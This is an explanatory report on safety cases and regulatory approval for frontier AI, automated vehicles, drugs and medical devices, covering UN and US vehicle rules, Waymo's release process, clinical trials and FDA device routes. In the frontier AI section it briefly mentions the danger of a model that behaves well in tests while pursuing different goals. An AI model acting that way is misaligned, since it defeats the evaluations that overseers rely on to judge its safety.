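Some engineers try to measure confidence by giving each claim a probability and combining the results. Suppose a case needs ten supporting claims to be true, and its authors are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the doubts are linked, perhaps because the claims all depend on the same hazard analysis, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The 95% figures are also judgements, often by people who want the case to succeed, so the final number can look far more exact than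 it is. Authors may do more good by marking the steps they are least sure of, so that reviewers can start there.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases make products safer. Industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed better than leaving it implicit. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also call the evidence poor, though they work at the University of York, where much of the method originated.

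The most favourable figures come from HSE's study of 13 offshore installations. The operators' risk estimates implied four deaths a year across all 13 before the improvements planned in their safety cases and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. However, these were calculations by companies that wanted HSE's acceptance, not counts of deaths. HSE also thought that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Of 21 companies in a related survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others mainly credited Cullen's report. Researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

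HSE also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72% said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. That is weak evidence of safety, because a bad safety case can reassure people just as well.

The evidence against safety cases is no stronger. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. Even if the comparison were correct, it would prove little about safety cases, since drilling for oil is more dangerous than most work.

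Better evidence will be hard to get because major accidents are rare and no company will develop the same product twice to compare two ways of assuring it. Habli and colleagues suggest studying how safety cases change what engineers do. They say much of the benefit may come from engineers understanding their own system better. If so, a company that hires consultants to write the case, or generates it automatically, may lose much of that benefit.

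### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, adopted safety cases despite this thin evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. In one early template, developers argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot give serious help with a cyberattack, and they use tests of the model's abilities as evidence.

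Feakins and colleagues want to keep safety cases for AI, but they think the early ones left out most of the work behind a traditional one. Developers mainly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also object that some AI researchers count only catastrophes as harm, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, although a model that pursues the wrong goal is hazardous well before it causes a catastrophe. One published template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. In the pump example, that would mean going straight from line 5 to line 1.

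Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised the old worry about bias again. He argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should collect evidence about risk instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case includes collecting such evidence from the start of development.

Their own example begins with the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers the danger that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it behaves well in tests while pursuing different goals. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from separate published studies, so the example is a pattern to follow and does not show that any particular model is safe. They also don't settle what level of risk is acceptable. They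 note that if human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk, and suggest using the British test of reasonable practicability to avoid this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk can be disproportionate, so under that test a developer could never stop reducing it.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, keep the structure of claim, argument and evidence. They doubt that developers can list every hazard and then freeze the design, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that build on it. Their templates therefore require each safety case to include the changes that would trigger a new check. The researchers reviewed 112 studies, mostly on AI, and found that authors often claimed a system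 was "no worse" than another without showing that the other was safe. Many did not say how independent or recent their evidence was, and at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on a system for assessing bids for government contracts, in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 made-up bids, inconsistency between the reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. They used this result to support the claim that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. But a person and a model who both favour well-written bids could agree and both be wrong. They also set the acceptable limit at 5%, so the new process could have passed even if it had been clearly less consistent than two people.

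## How does a car, with or without a driver, get onto the market?

An ordinary new car can go on sale in the United States or Europe without a regulator reading the safety case that ISO 26262 requires for its electronics. Regulators in both places rely mainly on physical tests of the finished vehicle, but the two systems differ in who is responsible for the tests and when the government looks at the results. Self-driving cars fit neither system well, because software makes the decisions that a licensed driver used to make.

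### One hatchback, two systems

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a new hatchback, with a steering wheel and pedals, in both Texas and Germany. For Texas, the car must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights, tyres, crash protection and much else. Each standard sets a required result and a test procedure. The brake standard, for example, requires a car at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. The maker may run the official test, or rely on simulation or calculation if that amounts to reasonable care. It then attaches its certification label to each car and ships it.

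NHTSA later buys some new models and pays laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the maker normally has to recall it. The agency can also require a recall for a dangerous defect that no standard covers.

Before selling a car in Germany, the maker applies to an approval authority. A "technical service", a testing organisation designated by the authority, runs or witnesses tests on representative cars. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved type, and returns later to check that it does. Once it has the approval, the maker issues a certificate with each car stating that it matches that type. Many of the detailed requirements come from UN Regulations made under a 1958 agreement. Members of the agreement accept each other's approvals, so the maker does not have to repeat a brake test for every country that applies the same regulation.

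The European check comes earlier, but its reliability depends on the tests, and an authority that examines a few early cars may miss faults in the ones people drive. Since 2020 the EU has adopted part of the American approach. National authorities must test cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine makers.

### What neither system tests

The official tests check software mostly by measuring how the car behaves in a few set conditions. In the American test of stability control, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other at about 80 km/h. One second after the steering ends, the car must be rotating at no more than 35% of its earlier peak rate. A pass is good evidence that the software can handle that manoeuvre on a dry track, but NHTSA learns little from it about what happens when a wheel-speed reading arrives late, which was one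 of the dangers Becker and colleagues found in antilock brakes.

No federal standard requires the maker to follow ISO 26262 or show anyone its code. The UN rules on braking and steering go somewhat further, because the maker must explain the safety concept behind its complex electronics to the technical service, which can then simulate faults and see how the car responds. UN Regulations 155 and 156 also require audited management systems for cybersecurity and software updates. These reviews cover the maker's design and procedures, but no authority tries to examine how the software behaves in every situation it might meet on the road. Official tests of automatic braking include at most a few scenes that check for false alarms, so they might never include the overhead sign that a camera mistakes for a lorry.

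A maker can also design a car to perform well only during the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. The cars had been approved by European authorities and by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which, unlike NHTSA, certifies cars before sale. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads. The case concerned pollution rather than crashes, but the same weakness could affect any approval that depends on a short, predictable test of software.

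### The UN rules for driverless cars

Now suppose the maker builds a robotaxi version of the hatchback, with no pedals. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while switched on. The conditions the system is designed to drive in are called its operational design domain, which might be the streets of one city at up to 60 km/h in any weather except snow. A driving test for this car would either be too short to prove much or give the developers a fixed list of scenes to prepare for.

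On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a different approach. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks international vehicle rules, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods with pass marks.

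The forum adopted the same requirements in two legal forms. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, whose other members recognise approvals granted under the regulation. The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country must turn into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and that 13 countries voted for the template.

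Neither text has yet changed what a maker must do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gives governments six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree, and individual countries can decline to apply it. The EU already has its own procedure for approving fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), Britain is likely to use the UN requirements for the technical part of its own scheme, and will add the authorisation and operator licences in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

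To get the robotaxi approved under Regulation No. 185, the maker must first show that it has a safety management system, meaning the people, rules and procedures it uses to find and control risks from first design until the last car leaves service. Auditors check, for example, who is responsible for safety decisions and whether they have the right training. They are looking for the kind of weakness that Haddon-Cave found behind the Nimrod's paperwork, which no test of the aircraft would have revealed.

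The maker then tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation lets engineers run a dangerous scene thousands of times, but the results are misleading if the simulated brakes or cameras behave better than the real ones. The maker has to show that its simulator is credible for the purpose. For example, the maker might run the same emergency stop on the track and in the simulator, compare the stopping distances, and then use the simulator only for speeds and surfaces where the two agree closely. If the system helps cause a collision during testing, draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) requires the maker to find the causes and show that it has dealt with them before approval.

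The maker brings all this together in a safety case, which the authority reviews and then runs its own tests to confirm the main claims. The draft guidance lets the authority choose test scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, the authority might test what the robotaxi does when snow starts to fall halfway through a trip.

After approval, the maker must keep monitoring the fleet. According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, it must report problems including accidents, critical situations, system errors and safety-relevant software faults, along with regular figures for mileage and operating time. Each car also needs a data recorder for automated driving, which records, among other things, when the system was switched on and off. Investigators need this information to determine whether a person or the software was driving.

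### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The robotaxi must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. But there is no list of competent and careful drivers from which the maker could calculate a crash rate for comparison.

Under proposed guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers can define this driver in more than one way, and no single approach is presumed better. A maker can model how a good driver behaves, such as how soon the driver would brake when a child runs out from behind a van, and compare the robotaxi with that model scene by scene. It can also use data on a population of real drivers, provided it selects and interprets the data properly.

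The two methods can lead to different conclusions. A robotaxi that never gets tired might crash less often per kilometre than a good human driver but react worse to a police officer's hand signals. The authority then has to decide whether the lower crash rate makes up for the weakness, which it can't determine from the benchmark alone. Two authorities could reasonably disagree, although each would have to recognise the other's approval.

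Some important matters are still unfinished. The working group left remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a stuck car, for a later version, although a robotaxi service may depend on it. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. In October Japan raised a harder problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing what the car does, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Engineers may be unable to say why such a system made a particular decision, or to reproduce the decision after a crash, which weakens both the safety case and any investigation. Japan has proposed working out whether these systems need requirements of their own.

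A long guidance document meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently went to the forum in November (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, supports the rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### American standards without a driver

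In the United States, many federal standards assume that a person is driving, and some test procedures need that person's controls, which is a problem for robotaxis without pedals. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes plans to adapt the standards on lighting, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear selectors. In June 2026 the agency proposed to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the braking performance requirements would stay the same, in an interview republished by Claims Journal as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

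Until the standards change, a maker whose vehicle doesn't meet them can ask for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox got one for its purpose-built robotaxis. Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin without going through the exemption process (Bode, 2026), and by September NHTSA was investigating whether the vehicles met the standards. Under type approval, Tesla would have had to show that they did before it could carry passengers.

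No federal standard covers how well the software drives, and removing the pedal requirement does not change that. A company can therefore fit an automated driving system to a car that meets the existing standards and certify the car itself. NHTSA has begun a separate rulemaking on how to assess such systems. The Office of Management and Budget lists it at the earliest stage, with a first request for comments planned for October 2026. NHTSA wants to identify "behavioural competencies", meaning things the car must be able to do, and then write objective and repeatable tests for them. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation also promises the first safety standards for automated driving competency. NHTSA is collecting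 comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

The emphasis on objective tests follows from self-certification. Morrison said a maker should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A maker can be certain that its vehicle meets a stopping-distance limit, but not that an expert would find its safety case convincing. That makes the UN template awkward for the United States, even though the American delegation voted for it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that votes for the template is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of it into its own rules, and to explain in writing if it finds it cannot.

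### A safety case that stays with the maker

Members of Congress have tried to combine self-certification with a safety case. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026, would forbid a company to sell an automated driving system without first developing a safety case for it. The case would have to describe the system and its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), include the hazard analyses, and set out the criteria the company used to judge performance. It would also have to explain how the car detects pedestrians, obeys traffic law and recognises when it is leaving those conditions. By September 2027 NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system.

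The company would give the safety case to NHTSA only on request. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had already objected to this arrangement when it appeared in a January draft. Brooks (2026) told a House subcommittee that the safety case was effectively "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves" and never have to hand in. He also objected that the draft offered companies protection from state rules in return for a document that no one was required to check.

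The objection is strong, given what happened with the Nimrod. Wilkinson's defence of safety cases depended on a regulator that reads each one and can refuse it. Under the bill, NHTSA might not read a safety case until after a crash, when the company's assumptions had already failed. Knowing that NHTSA could ask for the safety case would still give engineers some reason to be honest. But a small agency could not know which cases were weak without asking for them.

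The version introduced in February did meet some of Brooks's other complaints. It kept state authority over traffic law, registration and insurance, and provided that having a safety case does not exempt a company from common-law liability. It also required companies to report crashes and, for five years, the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

A replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), followed three days later. Under the original text, the safety case had to support the conclusion that the system would not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Under the replacement, the test is whether the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety", a phrase from existing vehicle law. The replacement also lists optional contents for the safety case, including the company's safety management system,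 its control of software changes and its monitoring of cars in use. The UN rules make safety management and monitoring compulsory. A safety case without them would cover only one version of the software on the day of release, which is a poor fit for a product that may receive new software every few weeks. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

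### California's stages

The US federal government does not approve automated driving systems in advance, so a robotaxi company's most important permission may come from a state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits in three stages since 2018.

| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | Some of what the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, ready to take over | Carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent; report collisions |
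| Driverless testing | Nobody | Test first in controlled conditions like those of the planned service; keep a communication link to the car; give emergency services a plan for dealing with it |
| Deployment | Nobody, or a customer | Fit a data recorder; certify that the car is designed to obey traffic law; certify that its own tests satisfy it that the car is safe |

A company that wants to carry paying passengers needs further permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which also treats pilots and full service, with and without a driver, as separate steps. In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had begun testing on public roads more than a decade earlier.

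The stages are one form of the limited release that the National Academies committee allowed for. They also let the state withdraw permission if the cars perform badly. They are less demanding as a technical examination, because at the last stage the company certifies that it is satisfied with its own validation, and the DMV sets no minimum standard for how well the software must drive. In 2025 the department proposed new rules that would extend the scheme to heavy lorries and set minimum test mileages.

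The SELF DRIVE Act could weaken this arrangement. As introduced, it would stop states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case, but would leave traffic law and registration to the states. Requiring a permit to run driverless cars on public streets resembles both a limit on their introduction and a traffic rule, and the bill leaves unclear which of these a court should treat it as.

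### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Whichever regulator is involved, someone at the company has to decide that a particular version of the software can drive without a person behind the wheel. Waymo has published more about this decision than most developers. Its 2020 paper *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* divides the work into three layers: the vehicle and its hardware, the driving behaviour, and the operation of the service. All three matter because a robotaxi with excellent software can still hurt someone if a sensor comes loose or nobody answers a passenger's call for help.

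Engineers test the behaviour layer's software on a large set of scenes in simulation and on closed tracks. They also drive it on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. When that person takes over, the engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise. In road data that Waymo published in 2020, 29 of the 47 collisions and other contacts came from these simulations. Counting only the real ones would have credited the software with its test drivers' good reactions. However, the simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved.

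Waymo's version of the competent and careful driver is a computer model of a person who is unimpaired and always looking at the danger. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated both the model and Waymo's software in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 such simulations, the model avoided 10 crashes and the software avoided 12. The model is a demanding benchmark because no real driver is always attentive, but 16 crashes is a very small sample, and Waymo built both the model and the simulations.

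In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo set out the company's approach to a safety case, in which the main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. They also say the company must keep checking safety as the fleet grows, because a prediction made before release may prove wrong.

A third paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), describes how Waymo reviews each candidate release against a dozen criteria, including system safety, cybersecurity, collision avoidance in tests, predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and field experience. Separate criteria stop good performance in one area from hiding a weakness in another. If a new release halved the number of minor collisions but was slightly more likely to hit a cyclist at speed, total collisions might fall while the risk of serious injury rose. Specialists judge the evidence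 on each criterion, and senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

These papers describe the questions Waymo asks but leave out the thresholds and the completed safety case, so an outsider can't tell how close a release came to failing, or whether managers ever overruled a doubtful specialist. The process also misses problems. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

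### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, gives outsiders a way to examine such a decision. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case but leaves the developer to choose and defend the tests, the mileage and the level of acceptable risk.

Most of the standard lists things the developer might have forgotten. For a robotaxi, these include what happens during maintenance, how the car responds to people in wheelchairs or unusual clothing, and whether the training data match the streets where it will drive. The safety case must address every mandatory item, but the developer can leave out a highly recommended one if it records a good reason. The list helps with the pump maker's problem of an incomplete hazard list, though it can't guarantee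 that every hazard is found.

UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. The developer's own staff may do it if they are independent enough of the project. The assessor checks whether the argument is sound and the evidence supports it, but does not repeat the road tests.

Once the cars are in service, the developer has to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. Suppose the case claims that the robotaxi passes within a metre of a cyclist at most once in 100,000 kilometres. If the fleet does so ten times as often, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why and correct the car or the case, even if no cyclist has been hurt. Under the UN rules, a developer could use the same measurements in its reports to the authority. In the United States, a company can still put a robotaxi on the road without following UL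 4600.

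## How does a drug or a medical device get onto the market?

A regulator approves a new drug only after trials on people. For medical devices, the requirements range from no review to a large clinical trial, depending on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. Most medical AI has reached the market through one of the less demanding routes.

### From the laboratory to the patient

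Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals to learn what it does, which organs it harms and at what dose. Massengill skipped this step before selling its elixir in 1937. In the United States, the company then sends the FDA its results and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects (FDA, *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results*, 2017). An ethics committee must also approve the plan, and participants must consent.

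Trials usually go through three phases.

| Phase | Main question | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the body handle the drug, and is it safe enough to study further? | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, at what dose, and with what short-term side effects? | A few hundred patients |
| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in the kind of people who will use it? | 300 to 3,000 patients, over a longer time |

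Companies adapt this pattern to the drug. If a drug is too toxic for healthy volunteers, they may combine the first two phases and test it only on patients. A drug meant to prevent an uncommon problem may need far more than 3,000 people in phase 3, because most participants would not have the problem even without the drug.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach an application for approval. Many drop out after phase 2. Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies that are ultimately approved* (2025) reports that only about a third of patients in these cancer trials received a treatment that went on to phase 3. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results* found that roughly half of the drugs entering late-stage development fail during or after their main trials, mostly over safety or effectiveness.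 Journals never publish most of the studies of those failed drugs, so a doctor who reads only journals will overestimate how well new drugs do.

The company running a trial can end it, the FDA can order a halt, and the ethics committee can withdraw its approval. Any participant can leave at any time. Large trials often also have an independent monitoring board, which reviews the results as they come in, while the patients and their doctors still don't know who is getting which treatment. The board can recommend stopping if one group is doing much worse, or if the drug works so well that it would be wrong to keep it from the other patients.

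### What makes a trial convincing

Some patients get better without treatment, and others feel better because they expect to. Researchers therefore need a control group, a similar set of patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA gives the example of the Exhale stent, a tiny tube meant to let trapped air out of lungs damaged by emphysema. In an early study with no control group, 35 patients had better lung function and milder symptoms after six months. Researchers then gave more than 300 patients either the stent or a sham operation, and after six months the two groups' results were no different.

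The groups must also be alike at the start. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might pick the stronger patients, and the drug would look better than it was. Randomisation leaves the choice to chance, which in a large trial roughly balances the groups for age, severity of illness, and even factors nobody thought to measure.

Researchers can lose that balance again when they analyse the results. NicVAX was a vaccine meant to help smokers quit by blocking nicotine in the blood. In a trial of 301 smokers, those who produced the most antibodies were more likely to stay off cigarettes than those on placebo. But they had not been randomly assigned to the high-antibody group, and they may have differed from other smokers in ways that also made quitting easier. Two larger trials, with about 2,000 smokers in total, found no benefit. In one, about 11% of smokers quit in both the vaccine and placebo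 groups.

Finally, before the trial begins, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the drug. Suppose they instead measured 20 unrelated outcomes and reported whichever looked best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each one, it has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

### Twenty-two disappointments

The FDA collected 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked promising in phase 2 and then disappointed in phase 3. Fourteen proved ineffective, one had a safety problem and seven had both faults.

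Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol and lowering "bad" cholesterol. In phase 2 it did both. Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million on the drug. In phase 3, researchers randomly assigned over 15,000 people at high risk to take either torcetrapib or a placebo, both alongside a standard cholesterol drug. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol as expected, but those taking it were 25% more likely to have a heart attack or another major cardiac event, and 58% more likely to die. The trial ended three years early.

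In engineering terms, torcetrapib passed verification but failed validation. The phase 2 researchers measured cholesterol correctly, but they wrongly treated it as a stand-in for heart attacks, which their trial was too short and too small to measure.

A trial that measures the right outcome can still mislead if it is too small. In a study of 44 people with the nerve disease ALS, every patient who took lithium with the standard drug was alive after 15 months, while 30% of those on the standard drug alone had died. A later trial followed more than 200 patients for 18 months, and half of the lithium group survived, compared with 59% of the placebo group.

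Disappointments like these would occur even if every phase 2 trial were honest and well run. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 2 and 20 of them work. If the trials pass 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, 16 effective drugs and 8 ineffective ones will go forward, so a third of the drugs that pass don't work.

The FDA chose its 22 cases from a larger pool to show how phase 3 trials are useful, at a time when others were looking for alternatives. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often phase 2 results mislead, but they show that it can happen with many kinds of product, including some that doctors already used for another disease.

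The FDA can approve a drug despite a bad surprise in phase 3. In trials of a long-acting injection of olanzapine, a schizophrenia drug, about 1.2% of patients became heavily sedated or confused after an injection. The FDA approved it on condition that staff watch each patient for three hours after each injection. The agency can also approve a drug for a serious disease based on a stand-in measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and has required companies to run confirming trials later. Patients get such drugs sooner, but some will take one that improves the measurement and still harms them, as torcetrapib did.

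### Three American routes for devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as bandages, and most of the class needs no review before sale. The infusion pump from the safety case example would be in class II, and a pacemaker is in class III. The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. Small businesses can pay a quarter of the listed amounts. The time goals come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 financial year.

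| Route | When makers use it | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Goal for FDA decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it | $28,653 | 90 days |
| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, can make it reasonably safe and effective | $191,020 | 150 days |
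| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | $636,732 | 180 days, or 320 with an outside advisory panel |

The existing device in a 510(k) application is called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker's data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Makers can often show this with laboratory measurements, without a new trial on patients. A device authorized through De Novo can serve as a predicate, so makers of later devices can use the cheaper 510(k) route.

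The time goals leave out the days when the FDA is waiting for the maker to answer questions. With those days included, 510(k) applications from the 2024 financial year took an average of 139 days, against a target of 124. Applications for premarket approval from the same year took 320 days if they didn't go to a panel, according to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The FDA had the file for 171 of those days and the makers for 149. MedTech Dive (2026) gives longer averages for decisions in the first half of 2026, about 156 days for 510(k) clearance and 599 for premarket approval, although a few very slow cases raised the second figure. None of these figures includes the years a maker may spend on trials before it applies.

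Nearly all the devices the FDA authorises take the lighter route. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 clearances through 510(k) in 2025, along with 27 De Novo decisions and 41 premarket approvals. Refusals are also rare. For the 2024 financial year, four of the FDA's device offices, including those for surgical and orthopaedic devices, found 1,580 (96%) of the 1,645 devices they ruled on to be equivalent. Makers withdrew or abandoned another 235 applications, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. Of the 63 applications for premarket approval that didn't go to a panel, the FDA found 8 "not approvable".

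There are good reasons for a lighter route. If a maker changes the casing of a well-understood pump, a new trial would inconvenience patients and teach doctors very little. The FDA also could not require a trial like torcetrapib's for 3,000 devices a year.

### Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, companies apply to a public authority for approval of a new drug, much as they do in the United States. For devices, the main check comes from a notified body, an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has authorised to assess devices. It audits the maker's quality system, reviews the technical and clinical evidence, and issues a certificate. The maker can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. For most of the lowest-risk devices, the maker itself declares that the product complies.

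Makers choose and pay their notified body, so a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. The FDA also charges fees, but an American maker has no rival agency to turn to. Until 2010, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body certified its quality system. Stricter EU rules, which have applied since 2021, require more clinical evidence and surprise factory inspections.

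Another of the FDA's 22 cases allows a rough comparison of the two systems. The CoStar stent was a drug-coated mesh tube that held open a narrowed heart artery. In a small study outside the United States, it seemed to work as well as other stents. It won European approval on that evidence, and European doctors used it widely. The FDA insisted on a large randomised trial, which compared CoStar with an existing stent in 1,700 patients. Within eight months, 11% of the CoStar patients had a heart attack, died of heart disease or had the treated artery narrow again, compared with 6.9% of those given the existing stent.

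This is a single case under the old European rules, and the FDA chose it as an example. If the stent had worked, Europeans would have benefited while Americans waited for the trial. But the case shows that a small study can miss a difference of about four patients in every hundred, which matters a great deal when thousands of people have the device in their hearts.

### The evidence behind AI devices

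The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

*Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes an analysis by the cardiologist George Siontis and colleagues of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology, such as programs that look for signs of disease in scans. Of all 903 devices, the FDA had cleared 877 (97%) through the 510(k) route and 22 through De Novo.

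Siontis and colleagues found that 505 of the 903 devices, or 56%, had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. For almost a quarter, the maker stated that there had been no such study, and for nearly a fifth it was unclear from the public documents whether there had been one. These figures reflect what a hospital can find out from those documents, but the FDA's reviewers may have seen other evidence.

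The most common type of study was retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the program on stored scans or records. This is a cheap and safe way to measure accuracy, but it can't show how doctors will act on the program's advice or whether their patients will do better. As with torcetrapib, a better measurement may not mean a healthier patient. A program might find more small tumours, for instance, and lead surgeons to remove many that would never have caused harm.

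A good accuracy study may be enough for a program that measures the size of a heart for a cardiologist to check. It is much less reassuring for a program whose output decides who gets treated first. Buyers also need to know whether the program works for their own patients, since accuracy can fall when a hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the study. Of the 505 studies, only 145 gave information on results by sex and 117 by age.

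### How equivalence can drift

A maker may choose a predicate (the existing device it compares the new one with) that the FDA cleared by comparison with an even earlier device. After several rounds, the newest device can be quite different from the one first tested on patients, although each step looked small.

Suppose the first program to detect bleeding on brain scans finds 95 of every 100 bleeds, and reviewers accept each successor as equivalent to its predicate, the program before it, if it misses at most two more per 100. The second program could find 93, the third 91 and the sixth only 85, missing three times as many bleeds as the first. The FDA has no general two-point rule, and many new programs are better than their predecessors. The example shows only that comparing each program with the one before it doesn't limit the total change.

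The intended use can also change gradually from one program to the next. One program might measure a spot that a radiologist has already marked, the next might suggest which spots to measure, and a third might move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. If the first program makes an error, the radiologist may notice the wrong measurement, but an error in the third can leave a patient with a brain bleed waiting for hours. Reviewers are supposed to refuse clearance when the intended use has changed, but they have to judge whether a difference amounts to a new use.

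A device can also serve as a predicate after its own predicate has been withdrawn. In 1998 the FDA cleared a mesh sling for incontinence partly because it was similar to another sling, ProteGen. A year later ProteGen's maker withdrew it because of complications, but the newer sling stayed on sale and could serve as a predicate for others. Later trials supported the newer sling, but most of that evidence didn't exist when the FDA cleared it.

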